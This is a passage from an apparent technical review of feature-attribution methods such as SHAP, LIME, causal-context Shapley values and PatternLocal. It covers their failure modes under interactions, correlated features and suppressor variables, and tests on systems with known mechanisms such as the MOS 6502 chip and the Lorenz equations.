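Both models predict 1 for her solely because she is an honours student. Yet her honours status scores zero in the first model and highest in the second. The models differ only in what they predict for arts students outside the honours programme. The dose example worked the same way, with outputs far from the patient's dose determining her score.

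### How common the reversals are

Marques-Silva and Huang also counted misleading explanations across all 65,534 non-constant functions that assign 0 or 1 to each combination of four binary features. They checked each function at all 16 inputs, which makes 1,048,544 explanations. They emphasize the share of functions with at least one misleading explanation, but a user who receives a single explanation may care more about the share of explanations that are misleading. The last column gives that share, calculated from their counts.

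| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Explanations affected (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The most alarming reversal is rare by this count. It occurs, for example, in the function that outputs 1 only when $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0), the zeros in the last three features guarantee an output of 0, whatever the value of $x_1$. Yet each of those three features scores −0.12, while the irrelevant $x_1$ scores +0.17.

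These percentages are not error rates for models in use. A random table of zeros and ones is unlike a credit model, and Marques-Silva and Huang treat every input as equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. Larger models could be better or worse, but the reversals also occur outside small tables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives general methods for constructing models in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score or a relevant one gets zero. Létoffé and colleagues describe misleading scores in a continuous model whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs.

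The logical definition ignores how likely different inputs are, as does the strict test that most LIME and Anchors explanations failed. A feature counts as relevant even if it could change the prediction only in combination with values that no real applicant has. Giving an irrelevant feature a nonzero score is a fault if the reader takes the chart as a list of what guaranteed the prediction, but a less serious one if she wants to know what usually goes with that prediction.

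### Corrected scores

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) blames these faults on the numbers that people feed into Shapley's formula and not on the formula. SHAP uses the expected output when a group of features is known. The corrected scores that Létoffé and colleagues describe keep the formula but replace the expected output with a simple test:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

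In the two-feature model, any group that contains $x_1$ is sufficient, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the college example, the outputs for arts students could no longer affect the ranking, as long as those outputs differed from 1.

The corrected scores still don't distinguish the two models in the example at the start of this section. At (1, 0), both features must be fixed to guarantee an output of 1, whether the model is the "exactly one" model or the additive one, so each feature scores ½ in both models. A reader still can't tell from these scores what happens when both features flip. The scores also have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

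Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on 11 datasets, using a tool called nuSHAP to estimate the corrected ones. They measured agreement on the top five features, with most of the weight on the first three, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation. That is too strong for the iris tree and for another small tree that averaged about 0.7, although rankings of only a few features tend to overlap anyway. On most of the other datasets, the average was below 0.5.

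The disagreement doesn't by itself show which ranking is better. For complex models, nuSHAP tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A group of features passes if no sampled input with the same values for those features gets a different prediction. When few sampled inputs share those values, a group can pass because it was barely tested.

### Scores for interactions

When single scores hide interactions, one remedy is to score the interactions too. Shapley values of order $n$ do this for groups of up to $n$ features. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) explains that these values start from ordinary Shapley values and add larger groups step by step, and that the higher orders change the result only if the model contains such interactions.

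For two features, the interaction score is how much more the pair adds together than its members add separately:

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

In the "exactly one" model at (1, 0) this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, and in the additive model it is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0. The full explanations are now different:

| | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
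| "Exactly one" model | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Additive model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A reader can now answer the question that could not be answered from the original scores. In the "exactly one" model, $x_1$ alone adds nothing to the average of 0.5, so the outputs at (1, 0) and (1, 1) must average 0.5. The output at (1, 0) is 1, so the output at (1, 1) is 0. The same reasoning about $x_2$ gives 0 at (0, 0). All four outputs average 0.5, so the output at (0, 1) must be 1. For the additive model, the same steps give 0 at (0, 1).

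The price is length. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that the decomposition becomes exact when $n$ equals the number of features, but by then there is a score for every possible group. For a model with 20 features, the list grows as follows:

| Largest group scored | Number of scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 210 |
| 3 | 1,350 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

Depending on the model, many of these scores may be zero or close to it, and a short list that includes a few interactions could then still be accurate. Calculating the scores also takes a lot of computation. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) reports that measuring exactly what ordinary Shapley values miss would take too much computation to be practical for language models, and uses an approximation based on pairs instead.

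Interaction scores that stop at pairs of features can mislead. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three binary features are 1. Knowing one or two of the features leaves the expected output at 0.5, so the output depends on all three together. Some interaction methods, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, give every pair a score of zero. The Shapley interaction index instead gives each pair ¼ or −¼, the average of the pair's effect when the third feature is unknown (0) and when it is known (0.5 or −0.5). A reader who sees only the pair scores will wrongly conclude either that no features interact or that there are three separate pairwise effects.

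Aghilar and colleagues describe this as an exact failure in a minimal case, not a universal impossibility. They propose giving each feature three numbers: what it contributes even in the least favourable context, what other features can replace, and what it contributes only in combination. In the three-feature model these are 0, 0 and ½. From these numbers a reader can correctly tell that no feature does anything alone, but not what rule connects the features.

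### What a proof settles about a model in use

A counterexample refutes a general claim, such as "a feature that scores zero doesn't matter", but it can't show that the claim fails for a particular hospital's model. To learn whether a trained model resembles the additive example or the "exactly one" example, someone has to examine that model or test its predictions under the relevant changes.

Proofs can also show that a practice is safe for every model that meets their conditions. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, study the common scientific practice of averaging the sizes of a feature's SHAP values over the data and discarding the feature if the average is small. The paper first shows that this can discard a feature the model depends on, even when the average is exactly zero. In its example, the data lie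 on a ring, so only certain pairs of values for the two features occur. To calculate the scores, SHAP combines one case's value for the first feature with another case's value for the second, and many of these combinations fall off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues choose the model's outputs off the ring so that the first feature scores zero at every point on it, although the output on the ring visibly depends on that feature.

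They fix this by shuffling every column of the data independently before calculating the scores, so that the scores also cover combinations off the ring. If a feature then scores zero everywhere, the model doesn't depend on it for any of these combinations. If its average score is small, removing it changes the predictions only slightly. The result also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating SHAP values, however poor its estimates are.

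This is a real guarantee, and it takes a few lines of code. Researchers can use it to decide whether to drop a feature, but not to learn how the remaining ones combine, since both features score 0.25 in both models from the start of this section. Dropping many features with small scores needs a further check, because small errors can add up, as they did for the hundred $b$'s that moved together. The shuffled data will also include combinations that never occur in practice, such as a newborn baby with a driving licence, and these can keep a feature's score large.

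## Correlated inputs and features that only cancel noise

Features in real datasets usually contain overlapping information. A tumour with a large perimeter also has a large area, and applicants with high incomes tend to have less debt relative to income. This overlap causes two problems for importance scores. The ranking can change when someone retrains the model on the same data, and a feature unrelated to the outcome can score as highly as the feature that predicts it.

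### Equally good models that disagree

Take two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.98, and the target is their sum. The best model is $x_1 + x_2$, but two others are nearly as good:

$$1.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\,x_1 + 1.5\,x_2$$

Each model misses the target by half the difference between the features. Because the features are nearly always close together, the average squared error is only 0.01, compared with a variance of 3.96 in the target. If the target also contained random noise with a variance of 1, it would typically take more than a thousand test cases to show that either model was worse than the best one. Yet the first model gives $x_1$ three times the weight of $x_2$, and the second does the reverse, so raising $x_1$ alone by 1 adds 1.5 to the first model's output and 0.5 to the second's.

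Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn it into a theorem about rankings. They consider three properties that people might want a ranking to have:

- **Faithful:** whenever a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
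- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Full:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and some other model scores the second higher. No ranking can then be full, stable and faithful. A full ranking must put one feature of the pair above the other, say $x_1$ above $x_2$. If it is also stable, it keeps that order for every model. But some model gives $x_2$ the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

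The proof depends almost entirely on this assumption. It is reasonable when nothing in the data or the training method distinguishes the two features, because swapping their roles in any model then gives an equally accurate model with the scores swapped. Real features are rarely that symmetric, so whether the assumption holds for a given pair is an empirical question. The theorem also sets a strict standard for stability, since one model among thousands that ranks the features differently is enough to violate it. The theorem doesn't apply to a bank that keeps using one fixed model, because that model's ranking stays the same.

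Caraker and colleagues describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that additivity to the total and linearity can't coexist. This is wrong, since SHAP has both. The theorem limits what users can infer from scores with both properties.

### How often retraining changes the ranking

To see how often rankings flip, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models, each built from many small decision trees, on a standard breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per tumour. A flip rate of 50% means that the order of two features is random. The rate was 48% for the largest perimeter and the largest area, which have a correlation of 0.98. It was only 2% for average area and average number of concave points, which have a correlation of 0.82, because one of them was clearly more important. Correlated features therefore swap places often only if they are about equally important.

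Of the 435 pairs of features, 37% had a flip rate above 10%. Part of this came from scoring each model on different patients, and the share fell to 23% when all the models were scored on the same test set. For neural networks, 87% of pairs were above the threshold. SHAP's sampling error explains little of that, because when Caraker and colleagues scored one fixed network 20 times with different background samples, only 11% of pairs were unstable.

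They then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each with different random seeds. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest.

| Datasets | Number | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 features | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 features or more | 43 | 40 (93%) |
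| All | 77 | 52 (68%) |

The paper's introduction says that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, but the survey didn't measure that. It counted a dataset if even one pair was unstable, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. Larger datasets have more pairs and so more chances to be counted, which probably explains part of the difference between the first two rows.

Caraker and colleagues also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will detect a pair with a true flip rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But the survey can also overcount. By their own calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs could easily qualify by chance. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common in benchmark data, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the counting method.

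A simulation of 10,000 loan applications used five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, and three other features. For 43% of the applicants who were denied, the top-ranked reason depended on which of 25 models the lender used. Rankings can be much more stable on real loan data. In a set of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lender, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but no correlated pair was unstable. Age was about three times as important as credit history, so retraining didn't change their order.

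### Averaging over models and reporting ties

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to give up the full ranking. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie when two features are too close to separate. Since two averages are almost never exactly equal, this requires a threshold. With $M$ models, they compute

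$$Z = \frac{\text{average gap between the two scores}}{\text{standard deviation of the gap} \,/\, \sqrt{M}}$$

and treat the order as unreliable when $Z$ is below 1.96. In simulated data with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%.

Feature pairs with nearly equal importance need many more models. For tumour perimeter and area, the average gap is only about 0.15 standard deviations, and the paper's formula requires about 120 models for a flip rate of 5%. The measured rate was 45% with 10 models and 30% with 25. The reported rate with 50 was zero, but only 50 models were trained in total, so every average of 50 presumably used the same models.

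DASH describes what a training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a scientist who wants a replicable finding but less useful for explaining one decision. If income and debt ratio were tied, a regulator would know not to read much into their order. But the model that refused a particular applicant might rely almost entirely on one of them, and she couldn't learn this from an average over models the bank never used.

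### A feature that only cancels noise

Correlation can also give a high score to a feature that carries no information about the target by itself. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use an example in which one sensor records a signal plus some noise, and a second sensor records only the noise:

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}, \qquad \text{target} = \text{signal}$$

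The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers the signal exactly. Suppose the signal and the noise are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. Both features then average 0, so each feature's Shapley value in this linear model is its weight times its value.

| Signal | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
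| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The average absolute score is 1 for both features, so a global SHAP chart would show two equal bars. But $x_2$ is unrelated to the target, which is +1 half the time whatever the value of $x_2$. In the middle two rows, $x_2$ even has the only nonzero score.

Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model that predicts the disease needs a patient's age to detect unusually high blood pressure. Age will then get a substantial importance score, and a reader may wrongly conclude that older people are more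 likely to have the disease.

### The case for a formal criterion

Haufe and colleagues argue that such misreadings persist because the field developed its methods before deciding what problem they should solve. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, never defined which features LIME should highlight, so the only standard for checking its answers is LIME itself. Axioms such as requiring scores to add up to the total are useful sanity checks, but they don't define a correct explanation either.

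As a first requirement, Haufe and colleagues propose the statistical association property. A method has it if a nonzero score always indicates that the feature is statistically related to the target:

$$\text{score of } x_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are not independent}$$

Their list of methods that fail includes nearly every popular one:

- Shapley values and SHAP, though the result for Shapley values may depend on how one defines the value of a group of features;
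- LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots;
- the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and two methods that pass the output backwards through a network's layers (layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition);
- counterfactual explanations, which search for a change to the input that would change the output;
- pixel flipping, a test of faithfulness that alters the highest-scoring pixels and measures how much the prediction suffers.

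The last item matters because researchers use tests like it to validate the other methods. If we remove $x_2$ from the sensor example, the best possible accuracy drops from 100% to 75%, since $x_1$ alone identifies the signal only when $x_1$ is 2 or −2. A method that gives $x_2$ a high score will therefore pass the test. Simple models have the same problem. The sensor model is just a subtraction, but reading it doesn't show whether $x_2$ carries information about the target or only cancels noise.

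Haufe and colleagues want developers to start from what users need to know, state it formally, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. They point out that different users need different things. No single list of scores can show a regulator whether a hiring model treats women unfairly, a doctor whether a diagnosis relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer which features she can delete.

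However, their criterion is too strict for some uses. In the earlier hallway light example, neither switch alone is statistically related to the light, but together they determine it. A method with the statistical association property would have to give both switches a score of zero. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) accept that scoring each feature on its own isn't enough, and look for a correction that removes suppressors without losing such combinations.

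### Correcting the scores with causal knowledge

Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against her doctor's instructions. Her blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates she ate, $C$ (in grams), on whether she has diabetes, $Y$ (1 or 0), and on random variation $U$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

In this simulated population, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfasts average 60 grams of carbohydrate with a standard deviation of 25. The random variation has a standard deviation of 10.

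Suppose the reading is 140. If the patient ate 40 grams, we would expect a reading of about 101 without diabetes and 141 with it, so the probability that she has diabetes is over 99%. If she ate 100 grams, we would expect 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, so the probability is only about 2%. A large breakfast can explain the high reading without diabetes. A good model uses this, so ordinary Shapley values give large breakfasts negative scores. Someone who didn't know how the data arose might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

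Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the whole population, and become related only when we compare patients with the same glucose reading, because both affect glucose. Statisticians call this collider bias, and it can arise whenever we hold fixed a common effect of two causes.

Martin and Haufe keep Shapley's formula but change how it treats the features that are already known, which they call the context. The usual calculation asks what $X_j$ adds to our prediction of $Y$ when we have *observed* the features in a group $S$. Theirs asks what it adds when somebody has *set* them by intervention, written do($S$):

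$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)]$$

If somebody artificially sets a patient's glucose to 140, the reading is no longer evidence about diabetes, and knowing her breakfast doesn't help interpret it, so breakfast scores zero. When somebody sets her breakfast, glucose is still informative, and knowing what she ate makes it more so. Glucose therefore gets the credit for the correction.

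In a second simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, contrary to the medical evidence. The causal version reversed this effect. It also changed some scores in real measurements of proteins in cells. Ordinary values gave the protein PKC a mixed or negative relation to another protein, PKA, but the causal version preserved the weak positive relation seen when PKC is considered alone.

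The correction requires a diagram of what causes what, which researchers often lack, and assumes that no hidden factor affects several of the variables. It also requires fitting two models for each feature and each possible context, so it becomes impractical with many features. The corrected scores also may not sum to the total. In the second row of the sensor table, if the noise in $x_2$ is a cause of $x_1$, the corrected scores are ½ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, but the output is 1.

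### Tests on images with planted shapes

Researchers can test whether suppressors affect trained networks, and not just small formulas, by using images in which they placed the informative features themselves and so know the correct explanation. Each image in the XAI-TRIS benchmark contains one or two four-block shapes, like Tetris pieces, on a noisy background. In the simplest task, the network must distinguish a T near the top left from an L near the bottom right. A correct explanation highlights only pixels where a shape can appear.

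Each task has two versions, one with independent noise in every pixel and one in which the researchers blur the noise so that neighbouring pixels are correlated. In the blurred version, a background pixel next to the T contains information about the noise on top of the T. A network can use that pixel to subtract some of the noise, just as the best model subtracts $x_2$.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) used four tasks with 10,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels each, including one task that moved and rotated the shapes and one that depended on a combination of two shapes. The researchers trained three kinds of model, each to at least 80% accuracy, and applied 16 importance methods. Their main measure was precision, the share of the highest-scoring pixels that belong to the correct set. For the fixed T and L, that set has 8 of the 64 pixels,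 so choosing at random would give a precision of 12.5%.

Precision fell when the background was correlated, as the theory predicts. Clark and colleagues then tried five ways of removing the correlations from the images before training, mostly forms of a standard procedure called whitening. Three of them raised average precision almost back to its level with independent noise, but the benefit varied a lot between importance methods.

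The same three procedures failed in a small theoretical example similar to the two sensors, where the best model still gave weight to the suppressor after the transformation. The only procedure that removed this weight replaces each feature with the part that the other features can't predict, but it was among the least effective on the images. A fix that works for two features may therefore not work for 64, and Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no general protection.

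Gjølbye and colleagues correct the scores after training instead. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation, such as LIME's, of the model near one input. It then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output across similar cases in the data. For the two sensors, the output is the signal. The noise doesn't vary with the signal, so $x_2$ scores 0 and $x_1$ scores 1. They also tried a case in which the target depends on a combination of two signals and a third feature records only noise. LIME, SHAP and the gradient all gave the third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

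The researchers tested PatternLocal on 40,000 larger images (64 × 64 pixels) and on brain scans with artificial lesions. It consistently outperformed the other methods on the planted shapes and highlighted fewer irrelevant pixels. However, they had first tuned every method's settings on a separate set of these images, and real problems have no planted shapes to tune on.

These benchmarks define a correct explanation by the relation between pixels and target. A method therefore scores lower for highlighting a background pixel, even if the network does subtract that pixel.

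### True to the model or true to the data

Defenders of the standard methods can reply that the model does use $x_2$, so a high score for it is right. In the second row of the sensor table, changing $x_2$ from −1 to its average of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, which matches its score of +1. Haufe and colleagues say that an intervention on $x_2$ wouldn't affect the output here, but that is true only if the change in noise also reaches $x_1$. Editing the $x_2$ column alone changes the output. A short list also couldn't safely omit $x_2$, because when $x_1$ is 0, the output depends entirely on $x_2$.

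This reply refutes the objection that the scores are wrong about the model, but it doesn't justify conclusions about the world, or even every conclusion about the model's behaviour. For example, if a hiring test gives women 10 points too few and a model adds 10 points back, sex will have a high importance score because the model uses it to correct the test's bias. An auditor might take the score as evidence of discrimination, but deleting the feature would bring the bias back into the model's output.

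Researchers often describe this as a choice between scores that are true to the model and scores that are true to the data. SHAP comes in both versions. To fill in an unknown feature, the marginal version draws values from the whole dataset, while the conditional version draws only values that fit the known features. The table compares both versions and the two corrections for the second row of the sensor example, where $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is −1.

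| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 | 1 | How does editing this input alone change the output? |
| Conditional Shapley value | ½ | ½ | How much does knowing this feature improve our guess of the output? |
| Causal-context Shapley value | ½ | 0 | How much does it reveal about the target when somebody sets the other feature? |
| PatternLocal | 1 | 0 | Does it vary together with the output in the data? |

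The marginal score suits a developer looking for a fault or an applicant who wants to know how the model would respond to a different entry on her form. But it can change completely when someone retrains the model. Conditional scores are steadier. For the two models at the start of this section, when both features equal 1, the marginal scores are 1.5 and 0.5 in one model and 0.5 and 1.5 in the other. The conditional scores are 1.01 and 0.99 in one and 0.99 and 1.01 in the other. The ranking still flips, and Caraker and colleagues prove that their theorem also applies to conditional SHAP when the features have equal effects. But the flip hardly matters when the scores are almost the same.

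That steadiness makes conditional scores less informative about the model. If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and the model uses only $x_1$, conditional scores give each feature half the credit, even though editing $x_2$ doesn't change the model's output. An auditor could wrongly conclude that a bank's model uses postcodes when it uses only income.

Scores that are true to the data can show a scientist which features are related to the outcome, but not which ones to change. In the sensor example, $x_1$ passes the statistical association test because it records the signal, but adjusting the sensor wouldn't change the signal. This is why Haufe and colleagues call their property necessary but not sufficient.

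## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Planted-shape benchmarks specify which pixels an explanation should highlight, but not how a network should combine them. Researchers also know how a few systems combine their inputs, because they designed the system, wrote down its equations or reverse-engineered a trained network. They can then compare importance scores with the system's actual workings.

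### A chip with 3,510 transistors

The MOS 6502 is a microprocessor from 1975 that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts photographed its circuits under a microscope and built a simulation of every transistor. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used this simulation to test the methods that neuroscientists apply to brains. In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall still started, meaning that the system drew the game's first picture.

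| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of them must be slightly off.)

The procedure resembles permutation importance, except that it scores a machine's parts instead of its inputs. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might conclude that they had found a Donkey Kong cell. Jonas and Kording call their own version of this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that can serve any program. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that one game happens to use a circuit and another doesn't. A transistor can therefore be necessary for only one of the games tested without being specialized for that game.

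An engineering student learns that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it to switch on other parts of the chip, such as the unit that adds two numbers, and then repeats the cycle. The list of necessary transistors contains none of this. It correctly answers the question the experiment was designed to answer, but it is little help with a new one. Someone could reasonably guess that a fourth game needs the 1,560 transistors that all three games need, but would have no idea which of the 386 needed by only one or two games it also needs. Even the 1,565 transistors that were harmless to remove one at a time may not be harmless to remove together, since some could be backups for others, and the experiment tested none of their 1.2 million pairs.

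Other standard methods did no better. The activity of five transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five is directly related to brightness. Pairs of transistors were nearly uncorrelated, yet the whole group was strongly coordinated, like the hundred small factors that moved together in the earlier example. A method that compresses all the activity into a few patterns detected the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, which are real features of the chip but reveal little about how it computes.

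Jonas and Kording think a better experiment would have helped. If the chip had run a program that repeated a single mathematical operation, the transistors that mattered would have been the ones that carry out that operation. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for one.

### Whether the chip is a fair test

The study divided neuroscientists. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that some people at an early presentation said they had thought of the same idea years before, while others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary from moment to moment, rewire themselves as they learn and have spare circuits that take over when others fail, while a chip runs separate software on fixed hardware.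 Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic, saying that researchers can attribute functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

Jonas and Kording accept that generalizing from chips to brains requires care. But most of the differences they list, such as the chip's single type of transistor and its lack of randomness, should have made the chip easier to understand. Spare circuits make removing one part at a time less informative, so they don't justify the method either.

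The analogy is closer in some respects for a trained neural network. Its weights usually stay fixed after training, and an experimenter can change any of them. But the network learned its organization, as a brain does and the chip did not, so no designer can supply the diagram.

Another reply is that the experiment removed too little at once. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tested this on a 19-unit network evolved to play Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, while random play averaged 148 and people averaged 1,652. They removed its units and connections one at a time, then in many combinations, and calculated Shapley values from 1,000 sampled orderings.

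Among single removals, cutting one unit's connection to itself did the most damage, but deleting that unit along with all 11 of its connections did almost none. The unit is the output for "do nothing". One input raises its activity, and its connection to itself lowers it. Without the self-connection, the network always chooses "do nothing" and the player freezes. Deleting the whole unit also removes the effect of the input, so the self-connection is no longer needed.

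Suppose that normal play counts as 1 and freezing as 0, with the rest of the network intact:

| Push | Brake | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 |
| Present | Removed | 0 |
| Removed | Present | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 |

The brake adds 1 when the push is present and 0 when it is absent, so its Shapley value is ½. The push subtracts 1 when the brake is absent and 0 when it is present, so its Shapley value is −½. The real scores had the same signs. Removing one component at a time had not revealed the push, because removing it while the brake remains changes nothing.

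Removing parts in combination therefore identified the right connections to study. But scores of ½ and −½ would also fit two independent connections, one that always helped and one that always hurt. To find the brake, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to measure how the connections interacted and watch the units' activity during play. They write that a Shapley value by default "does not reveal mechanisms", and present it as a way to decide which parts to study next.

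### Forecasting a system with known equations

The chip and the game-playing network test scores for parts. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested scores for inputs, using a system whose equations give the right answers. Edward Lorenz published it in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of convection in a fluid. Three numbers describe its state, and they change according to

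$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10\,(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x\,(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

We can use the equations to answer what-if questions that no ranking of $x$, $y$ and $z$ could. For example, a small rise in $x$ shifts the rate of change of $y$ by $28 - z$ times the size of that rise. The multiplier is +8 when $z$ is 20 and −7 when $z$ is 35, so the same rise in $x$ increases the rate in the first case and decreases it in the second.

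Over time, the state traces a shape like a butterfly, circling one wing for a while and then crossing to the other. Small differences between two starting points hardly affect a short forecast on a wing, but near the crossing they can determine which wing the system visits next.

Higgs and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict the system's state 0.25 time units ahead from its current state. A numerical solver takes 25 small steps to cover that interval. The network accounted for 99.99% of the variance in the test data. The researchers then applied seven explanation methods to its forecasts.

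To judge the results, they calculated reference explanations from the equations, without using the network at all. The starting point is the derivative $J_{oi}$, which is the rate at which forecast variable $o$ changes when someone nudges starting variable $i$. Meteorologists already use this quantity to trace forecast errors. But methods that measure different things need different references, so Higgs and colleagues built three:

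| Family | Methods tested | Reference from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Plain gradient | $J_{oi}$ |
| Baseline built into the method | Input × Gradient; three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation | $x_i J_{oi}$ |
| Baseline chosen by the user | Integrated Gradients; exact Shapley values | $(x_i - x'_i) \times$ average of $J_{oi}$ between baseline and state |

Here $x_i$ is the current value of a variable and $x'_i$ is its baseline value, for which they used the average state. Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient by the input's current value, which amounts to using a baseline of zero.

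The families' scores differ most visibly at the crossing, where $x$ and $y$ are close to zero. The plain gradient gives $x$ and $y$ their highest scores there, because a small change can send the system to the other wing. Input × Gradient gives them scores near zero, because it multiplies those large gradients by values near zero. Across 500 states, the signed scores of these two families were essentially uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02.

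Each family did best against its own reference. The figures for the two families that use a baseline were:

| Measure | Against its own reference | Against the other's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores with the right sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation between sizes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The second row leaves out a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions. That version had a correlation of 0.68 with Input × Gradient, compared with 0.95 for the other two versions, so changing a setting within a single method can change the explanation considerably.

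### Good forecasts with the wrong slopes

High scores against the matching references mean that the network had learned much of the real dynamics. But the agreement varied from place to place, and it was often worst where the forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues measured how unevenly the system stretches small differences at each state. As the stretching became more uneven, the explanations' error against their matching references fell for six of the seven methods (rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80), while forecast error rose slightly (rank correlation 0.23). The explanations differed most from the physics on the calm wings, where the network forecast well.

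A one-variable example shows how a model can predict accurately and still have the wrong slopes. Suppose the true outcome is $x$ and a model predicts $x + 0.01\sin(100x)$. The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but the model's slope is $1 + \cos(100x)$, which swings between 0 and 2 while the true slope is always 1. Training corrects a network's wrong slopes near the crossing, where they would soon cause bad forecasts, but can leave them in place on the wings, where they wouldn't.

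The mismatch is a measured case of the gap that Oh and Jin describe between a faithful explanation and the phenomenon. The explanation is not at fault, because the plain gradient equals the network's slopes exactly.

The size of the effect is less certain. A correlation of 0.23 is weak, and the argument links explanation error to forecast error indirectly, through the stretching. Higgs and colleagues also measured agreement by the angle between two sets of scores. The same slope error produces a larger angle where the true derivatives are small, so part of the pattern may come from the measure.

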